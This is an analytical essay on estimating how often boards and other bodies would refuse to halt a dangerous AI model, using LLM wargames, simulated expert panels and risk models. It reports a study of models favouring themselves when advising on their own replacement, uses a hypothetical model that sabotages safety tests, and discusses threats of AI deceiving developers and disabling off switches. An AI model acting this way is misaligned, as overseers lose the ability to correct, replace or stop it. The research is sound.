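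Three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 then simulated the same game, with 80 runs for each set-up. Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of them, meaning it chose those actions about as often as they did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The newest model matched the fewest, so we can't assume that better models make more realistic players. The test was also lenient, because with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a model could choose an action 15 percentage points more often than people and still count as agreeing.

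The models did better at showing which conditions mattered. China's behaviour changed what the experts did, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no clear difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and so did GPT-3.5, except that the crew's training also affected its choices. This gives some support for using simulations to compare conditions, although two of the three results the models had to match were findings of no clear effect.

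The discussions were much less realistic. Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when they were told to discuss the options to reach agreement. Longer discussions generally led to more aggressive choices, so an organiser could change the rate by changing the discussion length, a setting unrelated to the crisis.

Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no statistically significant difference to any of the models' choices. Hogan and Brennen point out that their own personas did make a difference. This may be because their personas stated a goal, whereas a model told to play a "pacifist" has to work out what that person would do. Another possible reason is that Snow Globe's players could answer freely instead of choosing from a list. If the first explanation is right, a simulated board with a "cautious lawyer" and a "reckless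 founder" may disagree less than those descriptions suggest.

If a simulation leaves out disagreement among directors, it can change how often the simulated board refuses a halt. The board of five directors who each had a 40% chance of opposing a halt refused about 32% of the time by majority vote. If a simulation gave all five the most common opinion, which is to support the halt, the board would never refuse.

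Simulated surveys have a similar weakness. *Population Fidelity* (2026) summarises evidence that models can come close to a population's average opinion while losing much of the variation within it. Aaron Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found that simulated survey respondents, or "digital twins", estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. His companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that they also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

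Language models predict survey answers more accurately on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated answers came within about two points of a real poll on President Trump's approval rating but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. They published their results with Verasight, a polling firm that surveys real people and so has an interest in whether AI can replace them. Whether a board would shut down a model is much more like the newer questions.

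In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi (2026) studied who believes and shares misinformation and found that simulated respondents' answers depended too much on their stated attitudes and hardly at all on the people they knew. A simulation with the same fault would underestimate how much a director's vote depends on her colleagues.

Nobody appears to have used newer models to repeat the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis. The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the model's moves coherent, and some of the moves divided the allies, but the experts thought the model was calmer and more logical than the Kremlin. The game is useful evidence about whether the model's moves were plausible, but it doesn't show how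 often human players would have made them.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Newer models played both sides in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash acted as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and an "accident" occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

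At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Human players in SIGNAL also used nuclear weapons more often in a final round they knew was coming, though the increase was much smaller. Researchers who give a simulated board 14 days to stop a model should therefore also try other deadlines, to check whether the result depends on the number of days.

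If a model treats a shutdown as a concession to a rival, simulated boards will refuse more often than real ones. But developers also train models to give safe answers, which may lead a model playing a director to vote for a shutdown. We don't know which tendency would be stronger, so a simulated refusal rate could be too high or too low.

An organiser could still separate signals from actions, as Payne did, finding that Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. Each company in a shutdown game would announce a decision publicly and then make its real decision in private. The record would then show any company that promised a halt but secretly continued, as some teams did in Intelligence Rising.

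### Whether the games measure people, models or instructions

Payne argues that simulation can become a powerful tool if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, an essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie (2026) doubt that simulation can replace human play. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, but a game between language models produces data about those models.

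They also suggest that models escalate because the text they are trained on is unrepresentative. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Text about AI shutdown may be just as unrepresentative. Novelists write about machines that escape, and companies publish their safety promises but rarely their board minutes.

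In a later essay in the same magazine, League and Dawson offer a different explanation, based on their own game about two nuclear powers with a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals, and they avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The instructions may matter as much as the model:

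| Simulation | What the instructions or rules emphasised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hogan and Brennen, two peaceful leaders | Avoid war at all costs | Armed conflict in 1 of 20 runs |
| Hogan and Brennen, two warlike leaders | Achieve the goal even if it takes a war | Armed conflict in 14 of 20 runs |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Players set their own goals | No war |
| League and Dawson, third version | One side must settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear weapons used |
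| Wolfe | A scoring penalty for escalation | No direct nuclear threat |
| Payne | Rival powers compete to win | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |

The table can't settle this question, because the models and scenarios also differed. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. They propose running one fixed model a few hundred times, varying only the goals and the type of move. It would be worth doing the same study for a shutdown game before anyone quotes a rate from one. Half the simulated boards could be given the goal of keeping the company's lead, and the other half no stated goal.

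More runs of the same model won't reveal its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. A model may also repeat its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. A model trained on *AI 2027* might similarly reproduce that story's 6–4 vote when a scenario has a committee, a suspicious model and a rival two months behind.

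League and Dawson disagree with Panda and Reddie about whether the behaviour of models is worth studying in wargames. League and Dawson expect people and AI systems to make more decisions together, which would make the AI's advice part of the decision. If a board asked its own model whether to shut that model down, for example, a simulation of the model's advice would be direct evidence, although researchers would still have to find out how often directors follow that advice.

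### A simulated panel of experts

Models can also replace the experts in an elicitation. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi* describes how to run one with language models alone. For questions about cyberattacks, the panel has five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Another model acts as mediator and writes the anonymous summary that the panellists read before revising their estimates.

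The researchers first tested panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity test and asked a panel to estimate it from other systems' scores. These panels answered only once, without a mediator. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for using the average of the other scores. The correlation between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

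They then compared full simulated panels with human experts. In a study of how AI might help criminals develop malware, two human panels differed from each other by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one of those panels by only 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 13. Agreement was worse on open-ended numbers, such as the number of attackers, and on the distant future. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under strong warming, the simulated panels' median was about half that of the human experts.

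Refusal is harder to estimate than the answers to these questions. The panels that estimated test scores had many similar scores to work from, and one of their largest errors came when the hidden score was higher than any they had seen. There is no list of refusal rates for similar boards. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, the correlation on two of the three tests became negative. The equivalent information about a board would be who its directors are and how they behave under pressure, and little of that is public. Even if the models agreed with human experts, that would be weak evidence, because both may rely on the same sources.

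The personas add less variety than their job titles suggest. In a study of ransomware, personas running on one model gave first estimates that differed by 2.4 points on average, and the mediator's summary reduced this to 0.5. Estimates from the same persona on two models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Five personas on one model are therefore much closer to one expert than to five. Anyone running such a panel should use models from several developers and publish the first estimates, since the final ones will make the panel look more certain than it is.

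Panellists in the ransomware study also misread a question. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000. The question was how much paying victims give, but four of the five panellists on each model started from 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000, the average across all victims. Researchers found the error by reading the panellists' reasoning and corrected it with clearer wording. A panel on shutdown refusal could make the same mistake by giving the probability that a dangerous system keeps running when the question is how often people refuse a feasible halt. Finding such a misunderstanding with a simulated panel takes much less effort than finding it after ten experts have spent a month on the question.

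### Asking a model about its own off switch

A language model that predicts whether people would switch off an AI model is predicting what might happen to a system like itself, and its developer may have trained it to respond to questions about shutdown in a particular way. Forecasts about ice sheets don't have this problem. Training a model to accept human control might lead it to predict that people will use that control sensibly, while training it on stories in which people ignore every warning might have the opposite effect.

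The closest test so far concerns models' advice on replacing an AI system. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace its current AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model considered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were identical both times, so a consistent adviser would make the same recommendation in both roles.

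Thirteen of the 23 models favoured whichever system they were playing in more than 40% of the scenarios. They brought up switching costs when playing the current system and dismissed them when playing its replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The bias remained when six models considered a current system that was a known security risk.

These models may have been resisting replacement, or they may have just argued for the side they were given. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure does not reveal motives. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with worse scores. One model's rate also fell from 33% to 20% when it was told in its instructions that this was an evaluation. If such tendencies also affect forecasts, two simulated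 panels could disagree about a board for reasons unrelated to it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether training biases language models' forecasts about AI shutdown. Researchers could ask models and human forecasters how likely a board is to refuse to stop an AI model, and how likely it is to refuse to stop a chemical plant, given the same warning, costs and rival. Suppose people put the chance of refusal at 40% for the AI and 30% for the plant, while the models answer 15% and 30%. Because the two groups differ only about the AI, something specific to AI shutdown is affecting one group's answers. If models from different developers also agreed with each other about the plant but not about the AI, their training would be a likely cause.

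### When to use a simulation, and when to trust its rate

The safest use of simulated players is to test a game before people play it. Running a hundred simulated games might show, for example, that a team can satisfy the rules by renaming the model. Panda and Reddie also recommend using models to draft news updates for each turn, prepare answers to players' likely questions and look for patterns in the transcripts afterwards. People still make the decisions in all these cases.

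Simulations can also help organisers decide which factors to study. An experiment with 160 human groups can test about three, but a simulation can test thirty, such as who chairs the meeting or whether the company has a backup system. The organisers could then test the two factors that had the largest effect in the simulation on human groups. They should also include one that had no effect, because models may miss something that people care about, such as the opinion of a colleague they respect.

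Using a simulated refusal rate would require much stronger evidence. The model would have to predict how often human groups refuse, how much that changes with the conditions, and how much groups differ from one another. It would have to be tested against unpublished human results, since its training data may include published ones, such as those of the International Crisis Wargame, which it could repeat. Checking the rate alone would take about 81 human groups, so simulation saves little on the first scenario. Simulation becomes worthwhile only if the model also predicts human choices in new scenarios not used to adjust it, and even then it predicts only what people do in a game.

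## Combining the evidence into one estimate

A game's refusal rate, a panel's forecast and a record of past halts measure different things, so averaging them makes little sense. Analysts can still combine them if they write down how each one relates to the real decision. The example below does this for one company's board. An outside laboratory has confirmed that the company's AI model sabotages safety tests, and engineers can stop every copy at any time in the next 14 days. The inputs are invented, so the results illustrate the method and are not evidence of how boards behave.

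### Five steps to a successful halt

In the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a committee advising the US government explains how to compute the probability of a scenario from a series of conditional probabilities. Each is the chance of one event given that the earlier ones have happened. A successful halt by the board has five steps:

| Step | Invented chance of success, if the earlier steps succeeded | Share of all cases in which the halt fails here |
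|---|---|---|
| The board believes the warning | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| It reaches a decision in time | 0.90 | 8.0% |
| It orders the halt | 0.70 | 21.6% |
| Staff obey the order | 0.95 | 2.5% |
| The halt stays in place until the repair | 0.80 | 9.6% |

Multiplying the chances gives the probability that the halt succeeds:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.38

The probability of refusal is therefore about 62%, which leaves a 38% chance that the halt succeeds. That chance would rise most, to 55%, if every board that reached a decision ordered the halt. If staff always obeyed, it would rise only to 40%. Fixing either the first step or the last would raise it to 48%. The gain is the same even though twice as many halts fail at the first step, because many boards that newly believed the warning would still fail at a later one.

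The number of steps can affect the estimate as much as the evidence does. Suppose an expert doesn't like to go above 0.9 for any step, so she gives each step toward shutdown a probability of 0.9. With five steps, her estimated probability of refusal is 41%. Splitting each step in two raises it to 65%, and using twenty steps raises it to 88%, even though nothing about the board has changed.

The election forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake about Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to pass. By late March Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied at most 25%, because he had given Trump no better than even odds at each of the last two stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low forecast at the start may have been reasonable, and criticises only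 the figures for the later stages. Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as explaining that anyone judging a later stage must imagine a world in which every earlier stage succeeded. A candidate who has already passed four stages is stronger than the one Silver had in mind. Likewise, a board that has believed the warning and met its deadline is probably more serious than most, so 0.70 may be too low for the third step.

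But using very few steps can hide how many things have to be true at once, as Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Setting the probability of each step too low would understate the danger in his report, which splits a catastrophe into steps, but would overstate the chance of refusal in the board example, which splits a successful halt into steps.

Carlsmith also calls his total a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all his premises being true. Similarly, a halt can succeed without all five steps. The directors might doubt the warning but stop the model as a precaution, or vote no and change their minds before the deadline. If either happened in a quarter of the cases counted as failures in the table, the refusal probability would fall from 62% to 46%.

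### From a rate in games to a rate in boardrooms

Suppose that organisers have run a game based on the same scenario 20 times, and that six groups refused to halt the model. Before seeing this result, the analysts treat every refusal rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. With r refusals in n independent runs, the updated belief is a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each rate now is:

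Beta(r + 1, n − r + 1) = Beta(7, 15)

The mean estimate of the refusal rate is 7/22, or about 32%, with a 95% chance that the rate is between 15% and 52%. This estimate describes only groups playing the game. The National Academies' committee calls information from similar situations "surrogate data", and analysts have to decide how well it applies to the situation they care about.

One way to do this is to add a shift to the log-odds:

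log-odds of real refusal = log-odds of refusal in the game + shift

In the example, the shift follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean reflects a guess that real boards refuse more often than players, because players don't lose any money by stopping. A shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 1.65. With a standard deviation of 1, there is still a 31% chance that real boards refuse less often than players.

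The median estimate for real boards is then about 43% (the mean is 44%), with a 95% range of roughly 8% to 87%. Ten times as many games would barely narrow it:

| Refusals in the games | 95% range for the game | 95% range for real boards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 20 | 15% to 52% | 8% to 87% |
| 60 in 200 | 24% to 37% | 9% to 84% |
| 30% of an unlimited number | Exactly 30% | 9% to 83% |

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes estimation error, which comes from a limited sample, from approximation error, which comes from the difference between a model and the world. The extra 180 games reduce only the estimation error. If the organisers instead kept the original 20 games and halved the uncertainty about the shift, the range for real boards would narrow to 16–74%.

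A standard deviation of 1 may even be too small. In the experiment with mice, making the choice real instead of imaginary lowered the log-odds of not intervening by about 1. Psychiatrists' predictions for Milgram's participants differed from what the participants did by more than 7 in log-odds, although this compares behaviour with a forecast rather than with a game.

To combine the games with the step model, the analysts also have to say how uncertain the step model is. Suppose they give its 62% a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so that the more certain one counts more, gives a combined estimate of 53% and a range of 21% to 83%. This range is narrower than either source's alone, but it assumes that their errors are unrelated. If the people who chose the step probabilities had already read the game results, the errors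 might have a correlation of 0.5, which would widen the range to between 17% and 87%.

Jackson and colleagues describe a better weighting method, used in weather forecasting, that gives more weight to models that have predicted well in the past. Analysts can't use it here until there are real refusals to check predictions against. Jackson and colleagues also suggest treating disagreement between models as information. Analysts should therefore look for the cause of the gap between the step model's 62% and the wargames' 43%. For instance, the players may have believed the warning more readily than the board in the step model.

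### Several chances to stop

Other bodies besides the board may be able to stop the model. Suppose a regulator and a cloud operator can, and that each of the three refuses to do so 60% of the time. The model keeps running only if all three refuse. If their decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.6³, or about 22%. If one cause determines all three decisions, such as a shared belief that the laboratory made a mistake, the chance is 60%.

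Safety engineers face the same problem when several operators could each catch an error. In reports on nuclear safety, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) uses "dependency" for the effect that one person's success or failure has on the actions that follow. One widely used method in the industry has five levels of dependence. Each level moves the probability of the next failure part of the way from its original value towards 100%: by a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. Applied to the three refusals, it gives:

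| Dependence | Chance of refusal after an earlier refusal | Chance that all three refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 22% |
| Low | 62% | 23% |
| Moderate | 66% | 26% |
| High | 80% | 38% |
| Complete | 100% | 60% |

The method concerns mistakes by plant operators, so its levels may not suit deliberate refusals. But strong dependence can arise even if the three bodies never speak to one another. Suppose a foreign rival is close behind in half of all crises, and each body refuses 90% of the time in those crises and 30% of the time in the rest. Each body then refuses 60% of the time overall, but all three refuse in 38% of crises, compared with 22% if their refusals were independent.

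Adding more bodies would help less if they all reacted to the rival in the same way. With ten such bodies, the chance that all refuse would be 17%, compared with under 1% if they were independent. A government that wants another safeguard should therefore look for someone who has different information or less to lose from a halt.

Dependence between decisions lowers the overall risk when a single refusal is enough to cause harm. Over three separate crises, a board that refuses 60% of the time has a 94% chance of refusing at least once if its decisions are independent, but only a 60% chance if one cause decides all three. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly points out that a tiny chance of harm per interaction with an AI system adds up over a year.

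### A loss-of-control estimate with a narrow range

A risk model published in June 2026 estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is very narrow for an event that has never happened, and most of the precision comes from assuming independence.

The model uses a bowtie diagram, which places an accident in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on each side may stop a threat or limit the damage. This model has six threats, among them AI systems that deceive their developers and AI systems that disable their off switches. The analysts gave every threat a starting probability and every barrier a probability of failing. They multiplied the figures along each path and added up the six results. For the threat to off switches, the most likely values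 are a 14% chance that it arises and failure rates of 65%, 60% and 40% for its three barriers:

0.14 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.40 ≈ 2.2%

Each input also had a low and a high value. A computer drew every input at random from its range, repeated this 1,000 times and recorded the totals.

Because the draws are independent, high values for some inputs largely cancel out low values for others. But real errors may all go in the same direction. For example, analysts who underestimate how capable AI will become will probably be too optimistic about every barrier. If all the inputs rose and fell together, the same published ranges would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 23%. This is the extreme case, and the correct interval is presumably somewhere between it and the one for full independence. When the analysts moved only the six starting probabilities together in their own sensitivity test, from their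 lowest values to their highest, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, well outside the published interval.

The central estimate also depends on the assumption that barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each path always failed together, at the rate of the most reliable one, the total would rise from about 12% to 38%. The analysts acknowledge that they modelled no correlations and may have underestimated joint failures. The narrow interval shows only that repeating the simulation with the same assumptions gives similar answers, though the analysts take it as a sign that the result is robust.

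*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to a survey question about that risk. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

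The bowtie is even less informative about refusal. In it, a global emergency shutdown is one barrier against human extinction or disempowerment and has a 70% failure rate. The reasons given for this figure include AI systems disabling their off switches, which would leave people unable to shut them down, and governments failing to enforce rules during a race, which can involve refusal. Nobody can therefore work out from the 70% how often people would refuse a feasible halt.

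The shutdown is also one of three barriers on that path, along with emergency isolation and international enforcement. If the three fail independently, the most likely values give a 23% chance that all of them fail (0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50). But governments unwilling to order a shutdown may be just as unwilling to isolate the system or enforce the rules. If the other two barriers always failed when the most reliable one did, the chance would be 50%.

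### Whether such a number helps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI mislead governments. A forecaster can justify a probability with data on similar events, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI extinction have no similar events or theory to draw on, so they can only guess. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts and the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters differed by at least a factor of 100, although participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

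A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone can estimate very small probabilities accurately, because rare events seldom happen to test those estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better.

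This objection is much weaker for refusal, which may not be rare once a warning has arrived. If the true rate were 30%, about 30 comparable decisions would usually be enough to show that a forecast of 30% was more accurate than one of 60%. Aircraft groundings and plant closures provide some similar cases, though analysts would disagree about which to count. Nobody yet has 30 comparable decisions about AI, so for now the estimate would rest mostly on judgement.

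Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection applies fully to this estimate. They argue that a government that imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's intuition doesn't count as one. A company forced to install an automatic shutdown could reasonably ask where the 43% came from. If the answer is that six of 20 groups refused in a game and the forecasters then guessed how boards differ from players, the company can at least dispute it.

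Supporters of quantification mostly defend it as a way to organise thinking. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make scenarios easier to compare and help identify the steps that most need a remedy, but they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. In the board example, an adviser who doesn't trust the 62% estimate could still act on the finding that ordering the halt is the weakest step, because that holds unless the step's true chance is above 0.80 or another step's is below 0.70.

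Research on nuclear war, where there is also very little direct evidence, supports this more modest use. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), an earlier volume from the same study, concludes that comparing the risks of different options may be more useful to a decision-maker than estimating the absolute risk.

Some decisions need an absolute figure, and how precise it must be depends on the decision. Suppose a law would make justified halts automatic, at a cost of $200 million per crisis, and that each refusal causes $1 billion of damage. The law is worthwhile if the refusal probability is above 20%. The mean estimate from the games is 44%, and it would still be 34% if the shift had a mean of zero, so the law looks worthwhile either way, despite a range of 8% to 87%. If the law cost $400 million per crisis, the threshold would be 40%,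 and the answer would depend on the shift, which nobody has measured. Quoting 44% to a minister without explaining that it relies on a guess about the shift would make her too confident in it.

### What an honest report of the number includes

A report on the board example could read:

*For a company board that receives a warning confirmed by an outside laboratory, and that could stop the model at any time in the next 14 days, we estimate a refusal probability of 44%, with a 95% range of 8% to 87%. Six of 20 groups refused in a game. We guessed that real boards are somewhat more likely to refuse; without that guess, the estimate is 34%. A separate estimate from five steps gives 62%. None of these figures includes cases in which a halt would not have worked.*

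The reader learns whose decision it is, what was counted and what was guessed, and how much the main guess matters. If the estimate covers several decisions, the report should also give the result with and without a common cause, like the 60% and 22% for three refusals.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than a single percentage for new or rare events with little data. These bands distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-ten risk well, but they would group refusal probabilities of 15% and 90% together. Bands for refusal would be better divided where a decision changes, such as at the 20% and 40% thresholds for the two versions of the law. A cautious regulator could also plan for the top of the range, 87%, as long as the report says that this figure is a deliberate overestimate.

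The estimate also needs a date and a list of its assumptions. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted analysts to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, and to update a model whenever the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. In the board example, the shift is the assumption to watch. If experiments with real money suggested that it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the median estimate would rise from 43% to about 67% without any new games.
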